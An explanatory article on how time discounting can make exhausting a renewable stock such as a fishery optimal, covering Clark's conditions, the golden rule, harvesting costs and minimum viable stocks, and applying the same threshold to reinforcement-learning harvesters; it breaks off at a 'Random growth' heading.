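# Time discounting and the incentive for learning agents to deplete renewable resources

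## What are a renewable stock, a discount factor and a learning agent?

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to compare costs and benefits in different years, and engineers build it into reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to maximise reward. Discounting matters for fisheries, forests and groundwater because these resources replenish over time, so harvesters choose each season between a catch now and a larger stock later. A harvester who gives the later catch little weight has a reason to take more today. Work on the economics of harvesting showed in 1973 that discounting alone can make exhausting a slow-growing stock the best plan for a sole owner. The same reasoning applies to a learning agent that maximises discounted reward.

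### How a renewable stock grows

A renewable stock is a resource that regrows by an amount depending on how much of it is left. The growth function G(x) gives the amount that a stock of size x adds per unit of time. The standard example is logistic growth:

G(x) = r x (1 − x/K)

Here K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unharvested stock stops growing. The intrinsic growth rate r is the stock's maximum proportional growth rate, which occurs when the stock is very small. As the stock approaches K, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and growth slows.

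Take a fish stock with a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes and an intrinsic growth rate of 0.05 a year.

| Stock (tonnes) | Growth per year (tonnes) | Growth as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| 250 | 9.4 | 3.75% |
| 500 | 12.5 | 2.5% |
| 750 | 9.4 | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

At 100 tonnes the stock grows quickly in percentage terms but adds few tonnes a year, because there are few fish to breed. At 1,000 tonnes it stops growing because there is no room for more fish. Growth in tonnes peaks at a stock of K/2, where it equals rK/4, which for this stock is 0.05 × 1,000 / 4 = 12.5 tonnes a year. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that a fleet can repeat forever.

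A fixed catch of 10 tonnes a year brings the full stock down to about 724 tonnes, where growth is also 10 tonnes a year, and holds it there. If the stock is already below about 276 tonnes, the same catch exceeds growth and reduces the stock to zero. A catch of 15 tonnes a year exceeds growth at every stock size, so it eventually empties the fishery, though this takes about 206 years from a full stock.

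Overharvesting here means taking so much that the stock stays below 500 tonnes, the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield in this case. Exhaustion means reducing the stock to zero, or to a size from which it cannot recover.

The logistic curve is a simplification. In modern fisheries models, growth usually peaks nearer 30% of the unfished size than 50%. Real populations also fluctuate, which makes it risky to fix the catch at the maximum growth. One bad winter can reduce a stock of 500 tonnes to 450, where it grows by less than the 12.5 tonnes caught each year. If the catch doesn't change, the stock then shrinks every year.

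### How discounting weighs a stream of rewards

The discount factor γ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. A reward two steps away has a weight of γ², and one three steps away γ³. To compare two plans, the agent adds up the discounted rewards of each, where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

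With γ below 1, even an endless stream of rewards has a finite discounted total. A reward of one unit per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 units when γ is 0.95. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) also puts an agent's horizon at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, beyond which rewards have little influence.

Powers of γ are used because they keep an agent's preferences consistent over time. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on training robots to handle objects, includes a short derivation. If an extra delay always reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, however long the agent has already waited, then the weight for a delay of t + s must equal the weight for t multiplied by the weight for s. The only continuous functions with that property are exponentials. An agent that discounts this way and prefers ten fish in year 11 to nine fish in year 10 will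 still prefer the ten when year 10 arrives. People often change their minds, and *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), a comparison of discounting across biology, economics and machine learning, cites many experiments in which discount rates fall as the delay grows.

Economists usually state impatience as a discount rate δ per unit of time. If Δ is the length of one step, the two measures convert as follows:

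γ = exp(−δΔ), or δ = −ln γ / Δ

| γ per step | Steps until a reward counts for half | δ if a step is one year | δ if a step is one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10.5% a year | 126% a year |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 5.1% a year | 62% a year |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1.0% a year | 12% a year |

A discount factor therefore means little until the length of a step is known. *Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time* (2021) points out that the factor depends on how often the agent acts, while the discount rate does not. In an agent that decides once a day, even a γ of 0.99 gives a reward one year away less than 3% of the weight it would have today. To match an ordinary discount rate of 5% a year, that agent would need a γ of about 0.99986.

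Engineers face this problem when they change how often a controller acts. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) sets γ = 1 − Δ/T, where Δ is the time between actions and T is a horizon fixed in physical time. In one set-up, the controller acted every 10 time units with a horizon of 100, so γ was 0.9. The exponential formula with a rate of 1/T gives almost the same value, 0.905. In another set-up, agents trained better with a fixed horizon than with a fixed γ.

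### How a learning agent harvests

Reinforcement learning describes a task through states, actions and rewards. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes a fishery this way. The state is the number of fish, the action is a quota, and the reward is the resulting catch. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "take 2% of the stock, or nothing if the stock is below 400 tonnes". The value function is the discounted sum of rewards an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows a given policy.

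In this fishery the reward counts only fish that the agent has caught. Fish left in the water matter solely through the value of the next state, and γ scales that value down. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts the two parts together. For a harvester with a stock x who takes a harvest h at the start of each step, and whose reward is the harvest itself, it reads:

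V(x) = max over h of [ h + γ V(x − h + G(x − h)) ]

The value of a stock is the largest achievable sum of today's catch and the discounted value of what the remaining fish grow into by the next step. For each fish, the agent can either catch it for one unit of reward now or leave it and get γ times the value that the fish and its offspring will have one step later.

Tannira and Bettencourt solve the simplest version, in which the stock left behind multiplies by a fixed factor A each step. If reward is proportional to the catch, the best policy is to take everything at once when γA is below 1 and to keep waiting when γA is above 1. With growth of 5% a step, A is 1.05 and the policy switches at a γ of about 0.952. A fish left for one step is worth 0.9975 of a fish caught now if γ is 0.95, and 1.008 if γ is 0.96. The policy changes more gradually with γ if each extra fish adds less reward than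 the one before. When reward rises with the logarithm of the catch, the optimal harvester takes a share 1 − γ of the stock each step, and the stock shrinks or grows by the factor γA. With the same 5% growth and a γ of 0.95, the stock shrinks by 0.25% a step. Logistic growth complicates both cases because the growth factor falls as the stock fills, and the best policy may be to take some fish and leave the rest.

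A harvester must know the growth function to solve the Bellman equation directly, but learning agents usually start without it. Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Over many repetitions, the estimates for earlier decisions come to reflect the later catches they made possible. This requires varied experience, because an agent that has never let a depleted stock recover has no data on what recovery is worth.

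Designers of reinforcement learning agents mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience, as Tannira and Bettencourt observe. It can also stand for the probability that the task continues for another step, and so reflect risk. It usually doesn't express a judgement about how much future catches ought to count.

### Three causes of overharvesting

The first cause is impatience, where the harvester expects the future benefit and would receive it, but gives it little weight. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, isolated this cause by simulating a single agent harvesting a logistic stock. The agent could take nothing, 20% less than the stock's maximum regrowth, or 20% more. The larger harvest gave a higher immediate reward unless the stock was degraded. Barfuss and Mann compared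 the best policy at a γ of 0.9 with the best policy under the average-reward criterion, which maximises long-run reward per step without discounting. In the smallest version of the stock, with six possible sizes, the undiscounted policy gave about a quarter more reward per step. With seven sizes, the two policies gave the same reward, so the reward lost at a given discount factor depends heavily on the stock.

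Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, simulated the extreme case, an agent that maximises only the current step's profit. The fishery had an intrinsic growth rate of 0.4 and a carrying capacity of 10, which gives a maximum sustainable yield of 1 per step. The agent took 1.5, the most the simulation allowed. For about 15 steps, while the fish lasted, it earned more than an optimal harvester. After that, it earned about a sixth of the optimal harvester's profit per step.

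Sharing can deplete a stock even when every harvester is patient, because the benefit of restraint goes largely to others. The classic illustration is the herdsman in the ecologist Garrett Hardin's essay on the tragedy of the commons. As Boyd and Richerson summarise it in *Tragedy revisited*, the herdsman keeps the whole benefit of an extra animal while everyone on the pasture shares the cost. In the fish stock, a fish left in the water becomes 1.05 fish next year. If ten boats have equal chances of catching them, a skipper who leaves one fish can expect about 0.1 of a fish in return, even without discounting.

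In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a video-game orchard where apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without destroying its supply. Groups of agents on a larger map, each learning from its own rewards, went through a long period of stripping the orchard in every episode. Because the maps also differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of group size, but the result fits Hardin's argument.

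The remaining cause is ignorance of what harvesting does to the stock, which among artificial agents affects only those that learn. In Rawat's fishery, several learners each harvested the same stock without competitors and with the same γ of 0.95, so neither sharing nor a difference in discount factor can explain the gaps in their rewards. Over 500 steps, two learners that assumed logistic growth and estimated r and K from their own catches earned 14 and 15 fewer units of reward than a harvester that knew the true values. Q-learning, which assumed no growth curve, earned 275 fewer.

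However, lost reward is an imperfect sign of depletion. A fixed, cautious catch of half the maximum sustainable yield lost 447 units in the same test but kept the fishery alive. Better evidence comes from another of Rawat's learners, a genetic algorithm that bred and selected constant harvest rules and, in some runs, drifted into catches that collapsed the stock. But those collapses had more than one cause, because the algorithm screened new rules partly on immediate profit.

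People make comparable mistakes. In 1998 *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* reported an experiment in which 83 participants, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each had exclusive rights to a simulated fish stock, so sharing could not explain overuse. On average, they built 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. The study attributes this to misperceptions of how the fishery works.

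An agent's ignorance can protect the stock. In the orchard experiment, apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes, as the agents went from moving at random to heading for the denser patches. The stock collapsed once they had learned to harvest quickly. An agent that is bad at harvesting can look like a careful one, and during training it may learn to harvest quickly before it learns any restraint.

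This makes it hard to infer a cause from behaviour alone. Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth in a reward and faster discounting produce identical choices, so a harvester who underestimates how fast fish regrow will act like an impatient one. Barfuss and Mann found the reverse effect. With a few coarse views of the stock, in which it could not tell neighbouring sizes apart, an agent earned about 1% more than one with accurate information, as though it had a higher discount factor. Simulations at least allow an experimenter to change one thing at a time, by raising γ, leaving a single agent in charge, or supplying the true growth function. Whether the cause is impatience, sharing or ignorance also matters for choosing a remedy, since a more patient agent may still deplete a stock that it shares with nine others or does not understand.

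## When is it optimal for a sole harvester to exhaust a stock?

A sole owner who knows how the stock grows has no competitors and won't misjudge its growth, so impatience is the only remaining cause of overharvesting. In 1973 Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, published two papers showing that, under certain conditions, an impatient owner makes the most money by catching every fish. Many fisheries economists had expected ownership to protect the stock.

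### What economists expected from ownership

In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon attributed overfishing to open access. Boats keep joining an unregulated fishery as long as fishing is profitable, and the stock falls until revenue just covers costs. Nobody has an incentive to protect the fish because nobody owns them, as Clark (2013) summarises the argument in *Mathematics and Resource Management*.

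A sole owner seemed likely to protect a fish stock, since an owner who leaves a fish to breed can count on catching its offspring. Gordon wrote in 1956 that conserving fish has the same economic justification as any capital investment, because it gives up some catch now for a larger one later. Anthony Scott had analyzed the owner's problem a year earlier, in an article without equations. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, point out that Scott already saw that an owner who cared only about the current season would fish the stock down as far as an open-access fleet does.

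In their 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery, James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner presented one of the first models to follow a fishery's profits over time. They concluded that a private owner would never take the stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. They allowed that an owner might still overfish through ignorance.

Clark first disputed this in 1971, arguing that an owner with a positive discount rate could well hold the stock below that level. Clark (1973) went further in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and a companion article in *Science*, showing that a rational owner might deliberately drive the stock to the brink of extinction. If so, giving a fishery to a private owner carried a risk that Crutchfield and Zellner had ruled out. Munro and Sumaila recall that the two articles caused a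 sensation, but that economists tended to treat the result as a theoretical curiosity with little bearing on real fisheries.

### Clark's two conditions

A sole owner does best to exhaust a stock when the discount rate is high enough relative to the stock's fastest growth rate and the last animals can still be caught at a profit. Both conditions must hold. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) states the profit condition as a price that exceeds the cost of catching one more unit even as the stock dwindles to zero. If the last few fish are so scattered that finding them costs more than they sell for, even a very impatient owner stops while some remain.

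The discount rate δ at which exhaustion becomes optimal also depends on costs. If fishing costs nothing, exhaustion is optimal once δ reaches r, the stock's intrinsic growth rate. According to Munro and Sumaila, Clark himself set a stricter condition, requiring δ to be above 2r.

The stricter figure, 2r, allows for costs that rise as the stock shrinks. Each fish left in the water then makes the others slightly cheaper to catch, which adds to the return from leaving it there. If the last fish still sell at a profit, and each further increase in the stock lowers the unit cost by less than the one before, this saving adds at most another r to the return. Under these assumptions, exhausting the stock is optimal whenever δ exceeds 2r. When δ is between r and 2r, the answer depends on exactly how costs vary with the stock.

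The argument applies to public planners as well as private owners. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, distinguish extinction under open access from "purely capital theoretic" extinction, which follows from one agent's plan for using an asset over time. That agent could be a monopolist or a planner who maximises social welfare. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, models a public decision, partly to exclude competition between harvesters, and still finds that extinction can be efficient.

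### The rule for the best stock

The simplest version of the theory assumes that catching fish costs nothing and that the price per tonne is the same regardless of when or how much the owner sells. The owner has a stock of size x and must decide whether to catch one more tonne or leave it in the water.

If the owner sells the tonne now and invests the money at an interest rate of δ, the investment pays the price of δ tonnes every year, forever. If the owner leaves the tonne in the water, the stock is one tonne larger and its yearly growth changes by G′(x), the slope of the growth function at x. The owner can catch this extra growth every year without reducing the stock. Leaving the tonne is therefore better when G′(x) is greater than δ, and selling it is better when G′(x) is smaller. The best stock x* is the one at which the two are equal:

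G′(x*) = δ

A higher price raises the value of a fish left in the water and the value of a landed fish by the same proportion, so the price cancels out of the comparison.

This is the case without harvesting costs of a more general rule that Clark and Gordon Munro published in 1975. Economists now often call it the golden rule of fisheries management. Fisher describes it as comparing the natural productivity of the species with the productivity of capital in the rest of the economy. The owner holds fish, like any other asset, only as long as they earn at least as much as the alternatives.

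For logistic growth the slope is r(1 − 2x/K). Setting this equal to δ and solving for the stock gives:

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

With a discount rate δ of zero, the best stock is K/2, the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. As δ rises, the best stock falls linearly, reaching zero when δ equals r. No tonne is then worth leaving in the water, because the slope of the growth function is highest when the stock is close to zero, where it is only r.

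The rule depends on what the last tonne adds to growth, which is less than the average tonne adds. In the example stock, with r = 0.05 and K = 1,000, a population of 300 tonnes grows by 3.5% a year, but the 300th tonne adds only about 2% of its own weight to yearly growth, because the fish compete for room. An owner with a discount rate of 2% therefore stops reducing the stock at 300 tonnes, even though the whole stock grows faster than 2%. At 500 tonnes an extra tonne adds nothing to yearly growth, and beyond 500 it reduces it. When fishing costs nothing, any positive discount rate therefore pushes the best stock below 500 tonnes, which makes some overharvesting, as defined earlier, optimal.

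The share of capacity that the owner keeps depends only on the ratio of δ to r. At a discount rate of 2%, the owner keeps 30% of capacity if r = 0.05, 48% if r = 0.5, and nothing if r = 0.02. A discount rate that has little effect on a fast-growing stock can therefore lead the owner to exhaust a slow-growing one.

### A worked example

Suppose the owner starts with the full 1,000 tonnes and each tonne sells for one unit of money. A simple plan is to sell the stock down to some size x straight away and then catch the growth G(x) every year. A steady income of G(x) a year is worth G(x)/δ today, so the plan as a whole is worth:

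(1,000 − x) + G(x)/δ

At a discount rate of 2%, the best stock to keep is 300 tonnes. The owner sells 700 tonnes at once and then catches 10.5 tonnes a year. That income is worth 10.5/0.02 = 525 today, which brings the total to 1,225. Holding the stock at 500 tonnes means selling 500 now and catching 12.5 a year, for a total of 500 + 625 = 1,125, while selling everything at once brings in 1,000.

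The plan that keeps the stock at 500 tonnes yields 2 tonnes more every year, forever, but is still worth less overall. Those extra catches are worth 100 today, and to get them the owner has to give up selling 200 tonnes at the start.

| Discount rate δ | Best stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Value of the best plan | Value of holding 500 tonnes | Value of selling everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
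| 1% | 400 | 12 | 1,800 | 1,750 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 300 | 10.5 | 1,225 | 1,125 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 200 | 8 | 1,067 | 917 | 1,000 |
| 4% | 100 | 4.5 | 1,013 | 813 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 |

At 5% interest, the owner does best by selling the whole stock. Investing the 1,000 from the sale would earn 50 a year, while the fishery can sustain a yield of at most 12.5 tonnes a year. Keeping even 100 tonnes would reduce the plan's value from 1,000 to 990.

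Exhausting the stock is also nearly optimal at discount rates well below the rate at which it becomes optimal. From 2.5% upwards, selling everything is at least as good as holding the stock at its most productive level. At 4%, the best plan is worth only about 1% more than selling everything, so a small error about growth or prices could lead the owner to catch the last 100 tonnes.

The discount rate can matter more than who owns the fishery. Munro and Sumaila think it reasonable to suppose that society's discount rate is lower than a private owner's. Both a private owner with a rate of 5% and a government with a rate of 2% would overharvest this stock, but the private owner would empty it while the government would keep 300 tonnes.

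In Munro and Sumaila's model, the owner fishes as hard as possible while the stock is above its best level, x*, stops fishing while it is below x*, and takes exactly the yearly growth once it reaches x*. If boats can catch only so much in a season, reducing the stock to x* takes longer and earns slightly less, but x* stays the same.

The same rule can therefore require a long wait before fishing. Suppose the owner has a discount rate of 2% and takes over a depleted stock of 100 tonnes. The best plan is to close the fishery until the stock reaches 300 tonnes, which takes about 27 years, and then catch 10.5 tonnes a year. This plan is worth about 306 today, compared with 225 for catching 4.5 tonnes a year from now on and 100 for selling the 100 tonnes immediately. Rebuilding a fishery can be profitable when the discount rate is below the stock's growth rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the owner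 would sell the 100 tonnes immediately.

These all-or-nothing moves come from the assumption that profit is proportional to the catch. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, finds that when each extra fish brings less benefit than the one before, the outcome can also depend on the initial size of the stock.

### The threshold for a learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent makes the same comparison one step at a time. Olson and Roy also study the problem step by step, using a discount factor and a Bellman equation like the one given earlier. They credit Clark with showing that the outcome depends on the stock's discounted marginal productivity, which is the amount one more unit left unharvested adds to the next step's stock, multiplied by the discount factor.

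If the agent leaves one more tonne in the water after harvesting, the stock at the next step is larger by 1 + G′(x) tonnes: the tonne itself plus the growth it adds. The agent gives those tonnes a weight of γ. Leaving the tonne pays when γ(1 + G′(x)) is greater than 1, so at the best stock:

γ(1 + G′(x*)) = 1

For logistic growth, this gives x* = (K/2)(1 − (1/γ − 1)/r), where x* is the stock left after each harvest. The term 1/γ − 1 is the growth per step that a tonne must add to be worth leaving. Since G′(x) is never more than r, the agent exhausts the stock whenever:

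γ(1 + r) ≤ 1

In this condition, r is the growth rate per time step of the agent, so the threshold depends on the length of a step. With r = 0.05 per step, the threshold γ is about 0.952.

| Discount factor γ | Growth a tonne must add per step | Stock left after each harvest (tonnes) | Later catch per step (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 399 | 12.0 |
| 0.98 | 2.0% | 296 | 10.4 |
| 0.97 | 3.1% | 191 | 7.7 |
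| 0.96 | 4.2% | 83 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a γ of 0.99 keeps this stock at about 40% of capacity indefinitely, and one with a γ of 0.95 exhausts it, although the two settings can look much alike to an engineer. The difference would be modest in a faster-growing stock. With an intrinsic growth rate of 0.4 per step, the rate in Rawat's simulated fishery, an agent with a γ of 0.95 and no harvesting costs would keep about 43% of capacity.

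The threshold is the same as in Tannira and Bettencourt's model with a fixed growth factor, because a logistic stock's growth factor is at most 1 + r. Above the threshold, a harvester in their model keeps waiting, whereas a logistic stock eventually reaches a size beyond which leaving extra fish is not worthwhile.

The Bellman equation gives a short proof that exhaustion is optimal below the threshold. Suppose that a stock of size x is worth exactly x to the agent, as it would be if the agent always took everything at once. Now let the agent leave an amount s after harvesting. Its reward is x − s, and the stock it will have at the next step, weighted by γ, is worth γ(s + G(s)). The total is:

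x − s + γ(s + G(s))

Logistic growth is less than rs for any positive s, so the last term is less than γ(1 + r)s. If γ(1 + r) is at most 1, the last term is less than s, and the total is less than x. The total equals x only if the agent leaves nothing. The assumed value therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, and when γ is below 1, it is the only bounded solution over the range of possible stocks. Taking everything is thus optimal at every stock size, including a full stock at the first harvest.

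### Why better training does not prevent exhaustion

A perfectly trained agent with a γ of 0.95 accounts for the fish's future breeding and every catch it would give up by taking them all now. The plan that is best at a γ of 0.99 leaves 399 tonnes and then takes 12 tonnes at every later step. Those later catches are worth about 1,187 tonnes today at a γ of 0.99, but only about 228 tonnes at 0.95, which is less than the 399 tonnes the agent would have to leave in the water to get them. At 0.95, the whole plan is worth about 829 tonnes, compared with 1,000 for taking everything now. Without discounting, the plan's total catch would pass 1,000 tonnes after 34 further steps and continue to grow.

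More training makes this outcome more reliable. Q-learning estimates returns discounted by γ, so as its estimates improve, the agent's policy comes closer to emptying the stock. Giving the agent the true growth function would have the same effect. In the Norwegian experiment described earlier, better information could have helped both the participants and the fish, but here an agent that left some fish behind would score lower on the objective its designers gave it.

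Many designers also meet Clark's profit condition without intending to. In a real fishery, the last fish are usually harder to find, and a sudden glut may lower the price. If the reward is the number of fish caught, though, the last fish earns the agent as much as the first. Unless the simulation makes scarce fish harder to catch, a shrinking stock gives the agent no immediate reason to slow down.

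Near the threshold, though, the incentive to take everything is weak. With a γ of 0.95 and a full stock, an agent that leaves 100 tonnes for one step and then takes the rest loses only 0.7 tonnes of discounted catch out of 1,000. An agent whose estimates are off by a tenth of one percent may not detect this loss and could leave fish behind by accident. Even at a γ of 0.90, the loss is only about 6 tonnes. If a trained agent in such a setting spares part of the stock, imprecise learning is a more likely explanation than restraint. Comparing discount factors well above and well below the threshold would test the theory better.

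The arithmetic is the same for the owner and the agent, but the owner can invest the proceeds and most learning agents cannot. An owner who sells 1,000 tonnes and invests the money at 5% can live on the value of 50 tonnes a year. The owner's discount rate is the return the money can earn elsewhere. The agent with a γ of 0.95 receives no reward after the first step, and its discount factor may have been chosen only because it made training easier. Fisher writes that extinction can be rational if the objective is to maximise the present value of the harvest. The owner has an economic reason for that objective, but the case for exhaustion by the agent depends on whether the designer had a good reason for choosing γ.

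## Which conditions make exhaustion more or less likely?

Clark's threshold is simplest when catching fish costs nothing, every tonne brings the same benefit, growth is proportionally fastest when the stock is almost gone, and nothing happens by chance. Real harvests depart from all four assumptions. Costs that rise as fish become scarce make exhaustion less likely, and benefits that level off as the catch grows can do the same. A minimum viable stock, a size below which the population declines to zero even if harvesting stops, makes exhaustion more likely. When growth is random, comparing the growth rate with the discount rate is no longer enough to determine whether there is an incentive to exhaust the stock.

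### Costs that rise as fish become scarce

Boats usually spend more time and fuel on each tonne when there are fewer fish. Let c(x) be the cost of catching one tonne from a stock of size x, and p the price of a tonne. The best stock then satisfies a longer version of the earlier rule, which Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, call the modified golden rule:

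G′(x) − c′(x)G(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ

The new term is the marginal stock effect. An owner who leaves one more tonne of fish in the water gives up a profit of p − c(x) today. In return, yearly growth changes by G′(x), as before, and each of the G(x) tonnes caught every year costs −c′(x) less. The total yearly saving, −c′(x)G(x), divided by the profit given up, is a rate of return that adds to the return from growth.

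Clark and colleagues assume that a boat's catch is proportional to the stock, so the cost of catching a tonne doubles when the stock halves. For the example stock, with r = 0.05 and K = 1,000 tonnes, suppose the price per tonne is 1 and the cost per tonne is 100/x, where x is the stock in tonnes. The cost is a tenth of the price when the stock is full, half the price at 200 tonnes, and equal to the price at 100 tonnes, which is the break-even stock.

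When the stock is 250 tonnes, leaving an extra tonne in the water adds 2.5% of its weight to yearly growth. It also lowers fishing costs by 0.015 a year, which is 2.5% of the 0.6 profit the owner would make by catching it. The total return is 5%, so 250 tonnes is the best stock at a discount rate of 5%. If fishing cost nothing, the same owner would catch the entire stock.

| Discount rate δ | Best stock if fishing is free (tonnes) | Best stock if a tonne costs 100/x (tonnes) |
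|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 550 |
| 2% | 300 | 400 |
| 5% | 0 | 250 |
| 10% | 0 | 163 |
| 20% | 0 | 127 |
| 100% | 0 | 105 |

However high the discount rate, the owner will not fish this stock below 100 tonnes. Below that size, the owner would lose money on every tonne caught and leave a smaller stock that is more expensive to fish, so even a completely impatient owner would stop. The rule implies the same limit because, as the stock falls towards its break-even size, p − c(x) shrinks to zero and the stock effect grows without limit, so some stock above 100 tonnes satisfies the rule however large δ is. If costs rise without limit as a stock shrinks, there is always a break-even size below which the owner will not fish.

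The protection is against exhaustion only. At 5% the owner still keeps just half the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

The price of fish affects the best stock only when fishing has a cost. Doubling the price halves the break-even stock to 50 tonnes and, at a 5% discount rate, lowers the best stock from 250 tonnes to 171. Halving the cost of fishing, through cheaper fuel or better equipment, has the same effect.

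The best stock also depends on whether the owner can resell the boats. Clark and colleagues show that an owner who can resell them should count their depreciation and the interest on their value as costs of fishing, while an owner who can't should count only operating costs. If boats make up half the cost in the example, an owner who can't resell them has a best stock of 171 tonnes until the boats wear out. A higher discount rate also makes fishing more expensive for an owner who has yet to buy boats, which partly offsets the incentive to deplete the stock.

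### Stocks that stay cheap to catch

Whether the last fish are expensive to catch depends on how the catch varies with effort and stock size. In 1977 the economist Vernon Smith concluded that the best plan for a species with a low enough growth potential ends in extinction. He had assumed that doubling both the number of fishermen and the number of fish doubles the catch. Sinn objected in 1982 that Smith's conclusion depended on this assumption.

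If each fisherman's catch depends only on the number of fish per fisherman, a small amount of fishing remains profitable however small the stock becomes. Suppose ten people can profitably fish a stock of 1,000 tonnes. One person can then fish a stock of 100 tonnes just as profitably, and so can someone who spends a tenth of the working week fishing a stock of 10 tonnes.

Sinn's reply was that the ocean stays the same size. One person searching the same water for a tenth of the fish will catch less. Sinn therefore followed Gordon's 1954 article, in which adding fishermen does not reduce the catch of each one at a given stock, and kept the rest of Smith's model. Extinction was then never optimal, even for a very slow-growing species. If one worker catches x^β, where β is a positive number, the owner should never reduce the stock below:

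(y/v)^(1/β)

Here y is the value of what the worker could produce in another job and v is the value of one unit of catch.

Sinn made an exception for animals that gather in herds or schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, where catches may stay high until the last haul. Munro and Sumaila describe small schooling fish in the same way. Catches of these fish vary little with the size of the stock, so β is well below 1.

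When β is low, rising costs do little to protect the stock. Suppose again that catching a fish from a full stock of 1,000 tonnes costs a tenth of its price. The break-even stock is 100 tonnes if β is 1, 10 tonnes if β is 0.5, and 100 kilograms if β is 0.25. Costs rise without limit as the stock shrinks in all three cases, so the theorem still rules out taking the last fish, but 100 kilograms of fish may be too few to rebuild a population.

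### Minimum viable stocks and small starting stocks

Under logistic growth, a few survivors can always rebuild the stock, but a population with a minimum viable stock cannot recover once it falls below that level. Sinn noted that costs cannot prevent extinction if the minimum viable stock is larger than the break-even stock. In the example with costs of 100/x, a population that needs 150 tonnes to survive would be certain to die out before fishing became unprofitable.

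Cropper examined what a sole owner would choose when a fish stock cannot recover below a minimum size. Tracy Lewis and Richard Schmalensee had stated in 1977 that extinction can be optimal even when the discount rate is below the species' growth potential, but Cropper found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one. However low the discount rate, extinction is optimal if the stock starts close enough to the minimum and the owner can still profitably catch some fish once the stock falls below it.

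The proof relies on how slowly a stock grows near its minimum. Growth is zero at the minimum, so a stock just above it takes a very long time to reach a useful size. As the starting stock gets closer to the minimum, this wait grows without limit and the present value of rebuilding falls toward zero. Catching the fish now brings in a definite positive sum, so it is worth more than rebuilding if the starting stock is close enough to the minimum.

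A version of the example stock shows how wide the danger zone can be. Suppose the stock dies out from any size below 100 tonnes, and that above 100 tonnes it grows each year by:

0.05(x − 100)(1 − (x − 100)/900)

If fishing is free and the discount rate is 2%, the best stock to hold is 370 tonnes, which yields 9.45 tonnes a year. An owner who starts with less can either close the fishery until the stock reaches 370 tonnes or catch everything at once.

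| Starting stock (tonnes) | Years of closure | Value of rebuilding | Value of catching everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 87 | 83 | 105 |
| 110 | 73 | 110 | 110 |
| 120 | 59 | 146 | 120 |
| 150 | 40 | 214 | 150 |

If the stock is below about 110 tonnes, the owner does best to exhaust it. At a discount rate of 1%, the range in which exhaustion is best extends only a few kilograms above the minimum, so Cropper's result holds at any discount rate but may matter little at a very low one.

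With a minimum viable stock, exhaustion is optimal from any starting size, even when the fishery is full, at discount rates above about 2.6%. Without the minimum, the threshold was 5%. The minimum lowers the threshold because the owner has to leave 100 tonnes in the water that could be sold today but produce no growth unless the stock is larger than that.

Cropper points out that open-access fishing may already have left a stock close to its minimum. Giving the fishery to a single owner might then not save the stock, because the owner's most profitable plan could be to exhaust it. A large fixed cost of fishing, such as the cost of locating the fish, could prevent this by making it unprofitable to pursue so few.

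### Benefits that level off

A sole owner who sells a large catch all at once may push the price down, so that each extra tonne brings less benefit than the one before. This gives the owner a reason to spread the harvest over time. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979) studied this case in *The optimal extinction of a renewable natural resource* and found that extinction is optimal when the interest rate is above the species' growth potential, but only from small starting stocks. If the starting stock is large enough, they show, extinction need not be optimal even at an infinite interest rate.

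An owner with an infinite discount rate takes whatever catch brings the most benefit at that moment. Suppose that profit peaks at a catch of 10 tonnes a year because selling more would lower the price too far. In the original example, which has no minimum viable stock, a full stock can sustain that catch forever, but a stock that starts below about 276 tonnes cannot. Whether this owner exhausts the stock therefore depends on its starting size.

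This protection also depends on demand. If profit peaked at 15 tonnes a year instead, even a full stock would eventually run out. A growing market can therefore remove the protection even if the discount rate and the biology of the fish stay the same.

Cropper's later article concludes that when benefits take this form and the stock has a minimum viable size, the discount rate matters less than in Clark's model and the size of the initial stock is crucial. In that case, a single threshold for δ is not enough to predict what an owner will do.

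### Random growth

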